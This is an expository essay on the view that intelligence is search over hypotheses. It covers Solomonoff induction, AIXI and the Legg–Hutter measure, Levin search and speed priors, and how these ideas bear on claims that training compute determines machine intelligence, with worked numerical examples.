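# Intelligence as Search over Hypotheses: The Theory and Its Link to Training Compute

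## The claim, its versions and the terms it needs

Some researchers hold that intelligence is essentially a search through possible explanations. On this view, a system learns by finding rules that explain what it has observed and continue to predict correctly, and more intelligent systems differ from less intelligent ones chiefly in how much searching they can do. The idea goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who published a mathematical theory of ideal prediction in 1964. It gained supporters as neural networks, the programs behind current AI, became more capable when trained with more computing power. If computing power largely determines intelligence, then anyone who can project its growth can try to predict when a given level of machine intelligence will arrive.

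### Three data points

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a small example of the problem any learner faces. An unknown rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a whole number in the same range. The learner sees that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11, and must predict what 0 gives.

Most people would say 0, because the rule "return the number unchanged" fits all three cases. The rule x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also fits them if numbers wrap around to 0 after 18, much as the hours on a clock wrap around after 12. The product is zero for each of the three observed numbers, so the two rules agree on those, but the second rule gives 9 for 0. About 288 quintillion rules (19 to the power 16) fit the data. They divide evenly among the 19 possible answers for 0, so logic alone gives no reason to prefer any one answer.

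Each of these candidate rules is a hypothesis. A program is a hypothesis written so that a computer can run it, and its length in bits is the number of zeros and ones in it. To succeed, a learner must favour some hypotheses before it sees the data. Its prior is the weight it gives each hypothesis in advance, and its inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer some hypotheses over others that fit the data equally well.

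The learner then uses Bayes' rule to revise the weights, multiplying each hypothesis's prior by the probability of the observations under that hypothesis and rescaling so that the weights add up to one. If every rule has the same prior, this doesn't help the learner predict the answer for 0. After three observations, it still gives each answer a probability of 1 in 19.

Now let the prior halve with every extra bit of program length. Suppose, for illustration, that "return the number unchanged" takes 10 bits and the cubic rule takes 25, while a rule with no pattern needs a program that lists all 19 answers, which takes about 82 bits. The priors are then 1 in 1,024 for the first rule, 1 in about 34 million for the second, and one half for all the lists together. Only 1 list in 6,859 fits the three observations. After the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the unchanged-number rule holds about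 93%, the remaining lists nearly all the rest, and the cubic about 0.003%. If 0 then gives 0, the unchanged-number rule rises to 99.6%. If 0 gives 9, that rule is ruled out, the lists hold nearly all the weight, and the cubic needs two more correct predictions to outweigh them.

The calculation depends on the programming language, and the ranking could reverse in a language with a short built-in command for the cubic. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any prior can pass for a preference for short descriptions in some language, so "simplicity" becomes a catch-all word for whatever one prefers. Experience alone cannot supply a bias either. They imagine a population of creatures, each born with one fixed rule and killed by any wrong answer. After three days, every survivor's rule fits the three observations. On the fourth day, the survivors do better than chance only if some rules were more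 common than others in the original population.

Generalization means good performance on cases outside the training data, and some kinds are harder than others. *From SLT to AIT*, a 2025 essay on the theory of neural networks, gives the example of a model that learns to classify animals from pictures taken outdoors. Classifying new outdoor pictures is easier than classifying indoor ones, because the indoor pictures don't come from the same source as the training data.

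A neural network is a large formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each setting of the weights makes the network compute one function, and many different settings can give the same function. Gradient descent trains the network by repeatedly changing the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error on the training data, not by crossing rules off a list. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that this takes. Inference compute is the number of operations the trained network uses while answering. Training and inference can run on quite different machines. A network that needed the newest chips for training will give the same answers on old ones, only more slowly.

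### Three versions of the claim

People who say that intelligence is search may mean any of three things, and an argument for one does not automatically support the others.

The most abstract version, the definition claim, holds that one can define ideal intelligence as weighing all computable hypotheses, that is, every rule that a computer could in principle follow. Solomonoff did this for prediction, by averaging over all programs that reproduce the data and giving shorter programs more weight. As Vitányi, in *A General System for Machine Learning*, sums up the result, one universal prior can stand in for any computable prior with almost the same predictions. Marcus Hutter extended the theory to agents that act as well as predict, and called the ideal agent AIXI. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, then turned it into a measure. The intelligence of an agent π is

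Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ, V is how well the agent does in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces that environment. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) puts this in words: add up the agent's performance in every computable environment, and let the simpler ones count for more.

The evidence on the definition claim consists of theorems and of arguments about whether those theorems capture what people mean by "intelligence". No experiment on a machine could refute the claim. Its weak point is that nobody can run the ideal. Legg and Hutter say the main drawback of their measure is that no program can compute K. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) reviews a proof that no predictor can be both computable and reliable on every computable pattern. He concludes that no truly universal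 prediction method exists, which is much less than the theory's advocates promise.

The approximation claim is that neural networks, and perhaps brains, carry out a rough, computationally feasible version of the same search. Lucius Bushnaq put it forward in a talk and then defended it against Dmitry Vaintrob and another researcher, Kaarel, in *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*. In his account, the settings of a network's weights correspond to programs. A function with few details to get right leaves many weights free to vary, so very many settings implement it and training is more likely to find one of them. Bushnaq hedged the idea heavily and called his slides an oversimplified story.

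Experiments and mathematics on networks can test this version. A central example in *Deep learning as program synthesis*, a recent essay that gathers the evidence for it, is a small network that learned to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 113. The network was trained on perhaps 30% of the possible pairs. It soon memorised them but did no better than chance on the rest. After much further training, its score on the unseen pairs jumped to nearly perfect. Researchers who examined the weights found that the network now placed the numbers around a circle and added them as angles. Both solutions fitted the training pairs, so something other than fit led the network from the first to the second. This is good evidence that a network can find a compact procedure, but it comes from one toy task. The essay acknowledges that such cases do not establish a consistent bias toward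 simplicity, and that gradient descent works nothing like a program that goes through candidates one by one.

The compute claim, the strongest version, holds that the amount of search, measured in computation, largely determines how intelligent a system is. Jacob Cannell argues that in both brains and artificial networks, given a reasonably efficient design, capability rises with the total computation that goes into learning over a lifetime or a training run. The writer Gwern Branwen takes a similar view. In his 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he described intelligence as search over Turing machines (simple mathematical models of a computer, which here amount to programs) and denied that any master algorithm lies behind it. Patel objected that his clever friends seem to have more general horsepower, which a large stock of special solutions would not explain. Branwen answered that this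 horsepower is compute, and that more intelligent people have "more compute in order to do search over more Turing machines". Evidence for or against this version includes measurements of models trained with different amounts of compute, comparisons of brains with machines, and the record of forecasts based on it.

### How the versions come apart

The definition claim can be true while the approximation claim is false. In one puzzle, a lamp lights when an odd number of certain switches are on, and the learner has to work out from many examples which switches count. A short program computes the answer, so an ideal predictor would soon give that program most of the weight. A person who knows some linear algebra can also solve the puzzle directly, but networks trained by gradient descent struggle with it. Vaintrob concluded more generally that what gradient descent can reach matters more than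 what a prior would favour, because there has to be a path of small improvements from a random starting point to the solution. Bushnaq agreed. This is a large concession, since it means that a network's preference for simple functions cannot by itself explain what the network learns.

The compute claim can fail too, and whether it does depends partly on how one measures intelligence. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, consider tasks with an automatic checker, such as proving theorems. Given unlimited time, a machine that submits every possible string of symbols to the checker will find any proof that exists, without having studied any mathematics. They call such a machine a savant. More compute lets a savant solve more problems, but it gains no insight that would help with the next one. Achille and Soatto would therefore measure intelligence as the rate of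 success per unit of time or compute, and a savant scores very low on that measure. Legg and Hutter's formula has no term for the time or compute used, so the same savant scores very high on theirs.

The compute claim could also hold without the approximation claim. If a system only memorised more cases as compute increased, and its performance rose steadily as a result, compute would still predict its performance, though nothing in the system would resemble a search for short programs.

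### Search volume, search efficiency and parameter volume

Much of the disagreement comes from running together three quantities.

Search volume is the total computation used to examine hypotheses. A thief who tries the codes of a four-digit bicycle lock in order, one per second, needs up to two hours and 47 minutes. A second thief would halve the time, and a fifth digit would multiply it by ten.

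Search efficiency is how good a hypothesis the search finds per unit of computation. Finding a word in a dictionary of 100,000 entries by reading from the first page means passing 50,000 entries on average. Opening it in the middle, discarding the wrong half and repeating takes about 17 looks. The second method is faster because it uses prior knowledge that the entries are in alphabetical order. Past learning helps in the same way. In *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a pseudonymous computer scientist recalls multiplying by repeated addition as a child, then memorising the one-digit table and using it as a step in larger multiplications. The essay adds that the line between such knowledge and inductive bias is blurred. If, by an extraordinary coincidence, an untrained network started with exactly the weights that another had reached through training, everything the trained network had learned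 would count as the untrained network's bias.

Parameter volume is the share of a network's possible weight settings that implement a given function. Two dice total seven in six of their 36 combinations and twelve in only one, so seven comes up more often without anyone searching for it. In the same way, if far more weight settings compute "return the number unchanged" than compute the cubic, a random setting that fits the three data points will probably compute the former. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof of a similar result for wide networks of a certain type, in which functions that a much narrower network could also compute take up a disproportionately large region of the possible settings. They leave open whether the effect extends to short programs in general and what it means for networks trained in the usual way.

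Training the same network for longer increases search volume but not parameter volume, which the network's design fixes before training begins. Experimental evidence that simple functions occupy a large share of the parameter settings therefore supports Bushnaq's account of why networks generalize, but it helps very little in predicting how much more capable a network would become with ten times the compute.

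### Is the claim too general to be informative?

In an online discussion of Branwen's phrase, one participant objected that "search over Turing machines" is so general that it yields very little insight, and that any assumption added to sharpen it might be wrong. Another had argued that nothing more principled is possible until we consider the particular world we live in. Our world follows specific physical laws rather than coming from a randomly chosen program, and intelligence in practice means being good at problems in this world.

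The complaint is fair as it stands. Evolution, a lookup table, a savant and a physicist can all be described equally well as searches over programs, so the description doesn't help us predict which will cope with a new problem. Appealing to our particular world in effect concedes this, because the interesting part of the answer then depends on facts that the phrase leaves out. Branwen's fuller account does include claims that could turn out to be wrong. He says, for instance, that one can typically extract from a large network a small model that does one particular task equally well.

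To test the approximation claim, researchers must fix the set of hypotheses and the measure of simplicity before they look at what a network has learned. They can then train the network on data that several known rules fit, as in the three-point example, and predict which rule it will follow on new cases. If networks regularly learned the longer rule, or if which rule they learned depended mainly on the details of gradient descent, that would count against the claim.

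Testing the compute claim requires first choosing a measure of intelligence and deciding whether it counts the resources used to find an answer. One can then vary the compute while holding the data and training method fixed, vary the method while holding the compute fixed, and see which makes the larger difference. The word "largely" in the claim implies that compute will. If two systems with the same training compute differ as much in measured intelligence as systems whose compute differs a thousandfold, that prediction is wrong, even though both systems are still searching over Turing machines in Branwen's sense.

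## Solomonoff induction: predicting by weighing every program

### No free lunch

The puzzle with 19 numbers illustrates the No Free Lunch theorems, which show that no method of prediction beats chance when averaged over all possible rules. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a simple version by counting. Suppose a rule assigns one of k outputs to each of n inputs, and a learner has seen the outputs for m of them. Then k^(n−m) rules fit what the learner has seen, and for any unseen input, exactly k^(n−m−1) of those rules give each possible output. The even split in the puzzle is the case where n and k are both 19 and m is 3.

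Testing doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a statistician draws rules at random from those that fit and checks each one on two more inputs until one passes. That rule is a random choice among the rules that fit all five observations, so on the other 14 inputs it does no better than chance. Restricting the search to a small family of rules helps only if the family contains a good rule. The families ax + b and x³ − 4x² + ax + b each have 361 members. The first includes "return the number unchanged", and the second includes the rival cubic. Statistical learning theory, which studies when success on training data carries over to new data, supports using small families but provides no reason to choose the first over the second.

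By the same count, experience with earlier puzzles can't supply the missing bias. Even after a learner has seen a hundred rules in full, each of the 19^19 possible rules comes next in an equal share of the ways the series could continue. Solomonoff instead based the bias on program length.

### The universal prior

Start with a universal computer U, meaning one that can run the programs of any other computer once it has a suitable interpreter. It reads its program one bit at a time and writes output bits that it can never erase. Now let a fair coin decide every bit of the program. The universal prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with the string x. Since any particular program p of |p| bits comes up with probability 2^(−|p|),

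M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum runs over the programs whose output begins with x. To avoid counting anything twice, the sum includes a program only if U needs its last bit to finish writing x. Solomonoff, in *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, calls these programs minimal codes.

Predictions follow from the ordinary definition of conditional probability. After seeing x, the predictor gives the symbol 1 the probability

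M(1 | x) = M(x1) / M(x),

where x1 is x with a 1 added at the end. In other words, it takes all the programs that have reproduced the data so far and asks what share of their total weight goes to those that write a 1 next. The shares for 0 and 1 can add up to less than one, because some programs write x and then never write anything more.

### A sequence worked by hand

Nobody can compute this sum for a universal computer, but a much weaker machine can illustrate the arithmetic. If the first bit of its program is 0, this machine copies all the later bits to its output. If the first bit is 1, the next two bits give a length from one to four, and the machine copies that many of the following bits to its output, then repeats them forever.

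Suppose the data are 010101. Three programs fit.

| Program | Length | Weight | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 | 5 bits | 4/128 | 0 |
| Repeat 0101 | 7 bits | 1/128 | 0 |
| Copy 010101 | 7 bits | 1/128 | 0 or 1, equally often |

The weights add up to 6/128. The weights of the two repeating programs and half the weight of the copying program count toward a prediction of 0. These total 5.5/128, so the predicted probability of 0 is 5.5/6, or about 92%. After four symbols, the same calculation gives 78%. If the seventh symbol is 0, the probability of the correct eighth symbol rises to 95%. If the seventh symbol is 1, only the copying program still fits, and the machine predicts 50% for each symbol from then on.

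### Dominance and the error bound

Half of all programs for the toy machine start with 0, and these copy coin flips. Together they act as a fair coin and carry half the total weight. A fair coin produces 010101 with probability 1/64, so M(010101) is at least half of that, or 1/128, whatever the other programs do.

The same reasoning works for U and for any computable environment μ, meaning any process that a program can imitate with the help of coin flips. Write μ(x) for the probability that the environment's output begins with x, and K(μ) for the length of the shortest program that makes U imitate it. A random program starts with those K(μ) bits with probability w = 2^(−K(μ)). When it does, U produces x with probability μ(x). All other programs can only add to the total, so

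M(x) ≥ w · μ(x) for every string x.

This property, called dominance, limits M's prediction loss. A predictor loses one bit if it assigned the next symbol a probability of one half, two bits if it assigned a quarter, and none if it was certain of that symbol. Over a whole sequence, these losses add up to −log₂ of the probability the predictor assigned to that sequence. By dominance, M's total loss exceeds that of μ by at most K(μ) bits, on every sequence and at every length. On the toy machine, "repeat 01" takes 5 bits, so M's total loss on 010101… never exceeds 5 bits, however long the sequence runs.

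The bound on squared error takes three more steps. First, write dominance with natural logarithms:

ln(μ(x) / M(x)) ≤ K(μ) · ln 2.

Second, split the left side into one term per symbol, since the probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its successive symbols. Averaged over the sequences that μ produces, each term becomes the relative entropy between the two predictions, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Third, use the fact that relative entropy is never smaller than the squared difference between the two predictions for 0 plus the squared difference for 1. The result is

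Σ over all steps of E[(error for 0)² + (error for 1)²] ≤ K(μ) · ln 2,

where E stands for the average over sequences from μ.

For an environment that takes 100 bits to describe, the total is at most about 69. Solomonoff gives half that figure because he counts the error for only one symbol. An error of 10 percentage points in both probabilities adds 0.02 to the total, so on average M can be that far off at no more than about 3,500 steps, however long the sequence is. The bound does not specify when those steps occur.

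This result is strong because one predictor covers every case, including environments that change over time or depend on their whole past. But it is most informative when the rule is short and the data are plentiful. A hundred bits is about 12 characters of text. For an environment that takes a megabyte to describe, the limit on the total squared error is about 5.5 million, so M could predict badly for a very long time without exceeding it.

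### Why nobody can compute M

Computing M(x) exactly requires identifying every program whose output begins with x. Some programs run for a billion steps before writing the next symbol, and others never write it. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell the two apart. We can still approximate M(x) by running all programs side by side and adding each program's weight when it finishes writing x. The running total rises towards M(x), but we cannot tell how much is still missing. A prediction is a ratio of two such totals, so it may rise and fall as it approaches its final value.

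Solomonoff didn't regard incomputability as a serious problem. He compared it to finding the shortest route through many cities, where people can tell which of two routes is shorter without knowing how much longer either is than the best one. He even called incomputability desirable, because a computable method always misses some regularity.

In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. It shows that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. Given any computable predictor, a program can calculate its prediction at each step and write down a symbol to which it gave a probability of at most one half. The resulting sequence is computable, yet the predictor loses at least one bit on every symbol and never learns the pattern.

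The toy predictor is computable, and a 0 followed by endless 1s defeats it. The predictor gives each of the first four 1s a probability below one half. After those four, no repeating block of up to four symbols fits the data, and the predictor gives every later 1 a probability of exactly one half. A designer could add a command for this sequence, but Putnam's construction would then produce another sequence that defeats the improved machine.

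Sterkenburg also applies the argument to M. A universal predictor should learn every computable pattern, and a person should be able to use it. M meets only the first requirement. Anyone who relies on approximations to M must decide when to stop calculating and make a prediction. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction produces a computable pattern that it fails to learn. Without such a rule, nobody has a method they could follow. Solomonoff's example of the cities doesn't resolve this problem, because an approximation can improve on the previous one and still lack the guarantee that made M attractive.

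### Powerful predictors can't be simple

A less ambitious goal is a computable predictor that learns every reasonably simple sequence. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) asked how simple such a predictor could be. He defined a predictor as learning a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it.

A single complex sequence may be easy to learn, since a predictor that always answers 0 learns any sequence that ends in endless 0s, however complicated its beginning. But to learn every sequence with a description of up to n bits, a predictor must itself contain about n bits of information. Legg's proof uses Putnam's construction, which runs a predictor p and reverses every answer to generate a sequence that p always predicts wrongly. The program for that sequence is p plus a short fixed instruction, so the sequence is hardly more complex than p. If p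 were much shorter than n bits, the sequence would be one of those p was supposed to learn. Legg also proved that a predictor of only slightly more than n bits can learn every sequence with a description of up to n bits.

The theorem rules out a short computable algorithm that learns everything, which fits Branwen's view that no master algorithm lies behind intelligence. But it has limited practical force, because the sequences it depends on are almost impossibly slow to compute. In the same paper, Legg proved that one fixed, short predictor learns every sequence whose nth symbol takes fewer than 2^n steps to produce once n is large enough. A simple learner can therefore be extremely general if it has enough time. To predict the symbol after the nth, Legg's predictor runs all programs of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each, which comes to about four trillion steps for one prediction after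 only 20 symbols.

Legg's last theorem shows that for n beyond a threshold, which he puts at roughly 1,000, an axiomatic system can't prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n, even though such predictors exist. He concluded that research on very general prediction would eventually have to rely mainly on experiments.

### From prediction to action

A predictor only watches, whereas an agent's choices affect what it sees next. Hutter's AIXI extends Solomonoff induction to this case. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment ν now gives the probability of each observation and reward, given the history and the agent's actions. AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in, so it uses a weighted mixture of all the computable ones:

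ξ = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν.

Let V(π, ν) be the total reward that a policy π can expect in environment ν. Later rewards count for less, and the total is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. AIXI is the policy with the highest value in the mixture:

π* = the policy π that maximises V(π, ξ).

Suppose such an agent can press one of two buttons. Button A always gives a reward of 0.5. The agent gives a weight of 30% to the hypothesis that button B always gives 1, and 70% to the hypothesis that it always gives 0. With one press left, the agent should choose A. With ten presses left and no discounting, pressing A every time earns 5. Pressing B once and then keeping to the better button earns 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4.5 = 6.15 on average. The agent therefore tries B without being separately told to explore.

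The Legg–Hutter measure from the first section is the same quantity seen from another side. The value of a policy in a mixture equals the weighted sum of its values in the separate environments, so

Υ(π) = V(π, ξ).

AIXI has the highest possible score because it is defined to maximise the same sum that defines the measure. Its score is therefore not independent evidence that either AIXI or the measure captures intelligence.

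Researchers still use both as a reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, places AIXI at the far end of a scale that runs from human-level AI through superintelligence. It uses the measure informally, with several cautions. AIXI is a learning procedure, so the fair comparison is with a network's design and training method. Comparing it fairly with a trained network would require giving AIXI the same training data. A specialised system may still do better on particular tests, since AIXI is optimal only on average over all environments. AIXI also can't represent itself, or another AIXI, as part of the world, because it isn't computable and so doesn't appear in any of the environments it considers. A 2025 extension of the theory addresses this.

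### How much depends on the reference machine

All these quantities depend on the choice of the universal computer U, but the effect on prediction is limited. A program for one universal computer runs on another if an interpreter is placed before it, so switching computers changes K by no more than the length of an interpreter. If the interpreter takes 1,000 bits, the switch adds at most 693 to the bound on total squared error. This increase is small over an endless sequence but may be decisive over a short one. Ebtekar and colleagues note that a suitable choice of computer can give M any distribution over sequences of a fixed length.

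An unlucky choice of computer does much more harm to AIXI. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that it can make AIXI behave absurdly forever. The paper's main example is a "dogmatic" prior, which can be built around any computable policy, however foolish. This prior puts a very high weight on an environment that looks exactly like the ordinary mixture as long as the agent follows that policy, but gives no reward forever after the agent first departs from it.

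An obedient agent never gets evidence against the threatening environment, so that environment keeps its weight, which is about 99% with the settings in Leike and Hutter's proof and a threshold of 1%. Disobedience can then earn no more than about 1% of the maximum reward, so AIXI obeys whenever the expected reward for obeying, under the ordinary mixture, is higher than that. If the policy predicts one bit in three correctly, AIXI does the same, which is worse than random guessing.

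Pure prediction doesn't have this problem because the next symbol appears regardless of the prediction, whereas an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. AIXI does learn to predict the results of its own behaviour, as Leike and Hutter point out, but it may never try anything better.

The measure of intelligence has the same defect: it depends on the choice of universal computer. For any computable policy, including one that does nothing, some universal computer gives it a nearly perfect score. For any version of AIXI, some universal computer gives it a score close to zero while other policies score close to one. AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy has this property, so it doesn't support AIXI independently of the choice of computer, as it had seemed to.

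Leike and Hutter call such computers unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring short interpreters doesn't solve the problem, because at a threshold of 1%, the computer with the dogmatic prior needs only 7 extra bits to run programs for the original computer. Forcing the agent to explore would reduce its dependence on the prior, but the known method makes it take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which carries particular weight because Hutter invented AIXI. This result damages the definition claim more than incomputability does. An ideal that nobody can reach may still rank real systems, but the Legg–Hutter measure gives no ranking until someone has chosen a computer, and some choice of computer can put almost any system near the top.

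### Does the theory justify Occam's razor?

Supporters often present Solomonoff induction as a mathematical case for Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Sterkenburg asks what the preference for simplicity contributes. The proof of the error bound uses dominance, which requires only that every computable environment have some positive weight. Cutting the weights of the million simplest environments to a billionth of their usual values would raise the bound for each by about 21, and the predictor would still converge in all of them. The same family of universal predictors can also be defined without reference to program length.

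Some preference for simplicity survives the objection. Weights on infinitely many environments can't have a finite total unless they eventually become small, so any such prior must favour some finite group of environments over nearly all the rest. But this is true whatever order the environments are listed in, so it gives no reason to put the ones people consider simple first.

Sterkenburg also rejects M as an ideal for machine learning to approach. For any computable prediction method, one can choose a universal computer and a time limit under which the method counts as an approximation to M. The claim that the field is moving closer to Solomonoff induction would therefore be true whatever researchers did. He thinks the advice to approximate M amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible. He recommends asking instead what inductive bias a learning method has and what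 kinds of data it suits.

Solomonoff had accepted much of this but drawn the opposite conclusion. He agreed that the choice of computer was subjective, but considered this useful because it let an investigator build in existing knowledge and still keep a predictor that would eventually learn any regularity. He compared this to a newborn child, whose body already "expects" air to breathe. After each solved problem, one could alter the reference computer so that later programs could reuse ideas from the solution in few bits. He and Sterkenburg agree that much of the practical work lies in choosing the bias, but disagree about whether universality adds anything after that.

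### Simplicity relative to existing information

Ebtekar and colleagues use accessibility in place of an absolute standard of simplicity. Information is accessible to someone who can refer to it briefly. The text of *Hamlet* is many thousands of characters long, but someone who owns a copy can specify it by its title. A long string q represents everything the learner already has, which could include the contents of a computer's disks and of the whole web. The prior M^q(x) is the probability that a random program produces x when it can look things up in q. A programming language that would need a long description from scratch now needs only a short command to retrieve its interpreter from q.

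Their main theorem compares this predictor with any rival. Write p for the rival's code and L for total prediction loss in bits. On every data string x,

L(M^q, x) − L(rival, x) ≤ I^q(p : x) + c.

I^q(p : x) is the algorithmic mutual information between the rival's code and the data, which is the number of bits by which access to p shortens the description of x given q. The constant c depends only on the reference computer. The proof starts with a universal predictor that has access to both p and q. It can run the rival's code, so it does at least as well as the rival, apart from a constant. M^q has access only to q, and by definition it loses at most I^q(p : x) by lacking p.

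If an exam's answers are 1,000 unpredictable bits, a rival with 400 of them in its code can beat M^q by about 400 bits, but only because those answers were already there. A rival whose code contains a million random bits unrelated to the exam gains nothing from them. An earlier bound used the total length of the rival's description, so it would have allowed a gap of a million bits in this second case.

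A clever designer cannot create the missing information either. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that if an r-bit program uses coin flips to write the rival's code, the code will on average contain no more than about r bits of information about the data. Luck can add more, but the probability halves with each extra bit, so the chance of 20 extra bits is about one in a million.

This is a better answer to the reference-machine problem than a search for the one natural computer. Two people with different knowledge will use different priors, and each has a guarantee against any rival they could realistically have built. The guarantee is only comparative, so if the world follows no pattern that can be found from q, M^q will predict badly, and so will its rivals. The paper favors this result over the older bound for computable environments because a person's knowledge limits the methods available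 to them but not how complex the world may be.

Sterkenburg's second objection remains largely unanswered. The theorem applies to M^q, which is no more computable than M. The authors only suggest that general AI systems could aim for something close to the bound when they have far more compute than the rival. The result also depends on how predictions are scored. Under the loss used here, an uncertain predictor can limit its loss by giving each symbol a probability of 50%. If predictors must instead choose 0 or 1 and are scored by their number of mistakes, there is a sequence on which M^q is wrong every time. The better of "always 0" and "always 1" gets at least half of that sequence right without containing any information about it.

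The theorem's most important limitation for the compute claim is that it lets programs run for any length of time. It treats anything that a short program could eventually work out from q as already available. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, seems far out of reach from the knowledge of 1960, but Ebtekar and colleagues remark that with infinite computation to search for good predictors, perhaps even Plato could have discovered it. They leave open how much of the design was a historical accident and how much follows from the task of predicting language. Because the theorem ignores running time, it can show that a rival's advantage must come from information, but not how much a real predictor would improve with ten times the compute.

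## What searching through programs costs

Solomonoff's ideal predictor can run every program with no time limit. In 1973, the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin described a search method whose computing time we can calculate. It applies to problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number or a proof of a theorem. The user supplies a checker that accepts or rejects any proposed answer, and the method searches for a program whose output the checker accepts.

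### Sharing time among programs

Trying programs one after another fails because the search gets stuck on the first program that never stops. Levin's method instead runs all programs in parallel and gives each ℓ-bit program 2^(−ℓ) of the total time, so a 3-bit program gets 1/8 of the time and a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024. The shares add up to at most 1 as long as no program is the beginning of another.

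Suppose a program of ℓ bits would solve the problem in t steps, including the time to check its answer. The search succeeds within 2^ℓ · t total steps, because by then it has spent t steps on this program. It may succeed sooner if another program finds an answer first. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes this search as the fastest known general way to solve such problems, up to a factor that is typically large.

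An ordinary computer can do the same in rounds:

1. Choose a total time limit T.
2. Run each program for up to T · 2^(−ℓ) steps, where ℓ is its own length, and check any answer it gives.
3. If no answer passes, double T and start again.

If the solver is 10 bits long and needs 1,024 steps, the search succeeds in the round where T is 2^20, or about a million. All the earlier rounds together take fewer steps than this one, so the whole search takes fewer than 2.1 million steps.

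Solomonoff generalized the rule by letting time shares follow any prior. A solution with running time t and prior probability p then takes about t/p to find. Levin's bound is the case where p is 2^(−ℓ). When the solution is the one a trainer already knows, Solomonoff called t/p the problem's "conceptual jump size". The machine may find a better solution than the trainer's, so the jump size is only an upper limit on how long a particular machine will need at a particular point in its education.

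### What a hundred million times more compute buys

Under Levin's bound, each extra bit of program length doubles the compute the search needs. Ten times more compute therefore extends the search to programs about 3.3 bits longer, and an increase from 10^18 to 10^26 operations extends it by about 27 bits.

| Total operations | Longest solver within reach if it runs in one step | Longest solver within reach if it runs in a million steps |
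|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 59 bits | 39 bits |
| 10^22 | 73 bits | 53 bits |
| 10^26 | 86 bits | 66 bits |

A hundred million times more compute extends the search by about 27 bits, or a little over three characters of ordinary text. How much a program can do with those extra bits depends on the programming language. In a language with 512 built-in commands, each command takes 9 bits, so the search can reach programs three commands longer.

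Solomonoff worked through an example of how experience can shorten the search. A candidate solution takes a microsecond to test and has a prior probability of 10^(−16), which corresponds to about 53 bits. Finding it takes 10^10 seconds, or more than 300 years. If the machine has learned from earlier problems to describe such solutions in half as many bits, perhaps by giving short names to recurring pieces of code, the probability rises to 10^(−8) and the search takes 100 seconds.

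This saving is also a factor of 10^8, so halving the description of one 53-bit solution helps the search as much as increasing compute from 10^18 to 10^26 operations. For longer solutions, experience has an even larger advantage over compute. Halving a 200-bit description saves 100 bits, or a factor of about 10^30, while the same increase in compute still extends the search by only 27 bits.

### Charging for running time

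Taking logarithms of Levin's bound turns the product of 2^ℓ and t into a sum, and this sum gives a measure of complexity that includes time:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of |p| + log₂ t, over all programs p that produce x in t steps.

Levin's search finds answers roughly in order of the program's length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it takes. This sum is 70 for both a 30-bit program that takes 2^40 steps and a 60-bit program that takes 2^10 steps.

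Kt and ordinary Kolmogorov complexity can differ enormously. Suppose someone has a cipher, a message and its encrypted form, but not the 256-bit key. A very short program can identify the key by trying every possibility, so by Kolmogorov's measure the key adds almost no information to what this person already has. But the program takes up to about 2^256 steps. Levin's measure, Kt, counts that running time and so rates the search at least as high as writing out the key's 256 bits, which fits the fact that the person can't read other messages encrypted with that key.

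A speed prior applies the same charge to prediction. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first one in 2002, and Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, introduced a variant based directly on Kt:

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x),

where the sum runs over the programs that produce x and t(p, x) is the time p takes. If two programs of equal length fit the data and one runs a million times faster, it gets a million times more weight.

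We can use the dominance argument from the previous section to bound this predictor's mistakes. Suppose a 100-bit program takes n² steps to write the first n symbols of a sequence. Its weight is 2^(−100)/n², so the predictor's total loss is at most 100 + 2 log₂ n bits, or at most 140 bits after a million symbols. Each wrong guess adds at least one bit to the loss, so the predictor makes at most 140 mistakes in the first million symbols, compared with at most 100 for Solomonoff's M. The predictor's bound keeps growing with n, but only logarithmically.

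Filan and colleagues proved a similar result for random environments whose probabilities an algorithm can estimate in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the data's length. They also worked out how much computation the two speed priors require.

| Prior | Weight of a program with ℓ bits and t steps | Time to compute, at worst | Proven to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
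| M | 2^(−ℓ) | Not computable | All computable environments |
| S_Kt | 2^(−ℓ)/t | Doubly exponential | Environments estimable in polynomial time |
| Schmidhuber's prior | About 2^(−2ℓ)/t | Exponential | Deterministic sequences computable in polynomial time |

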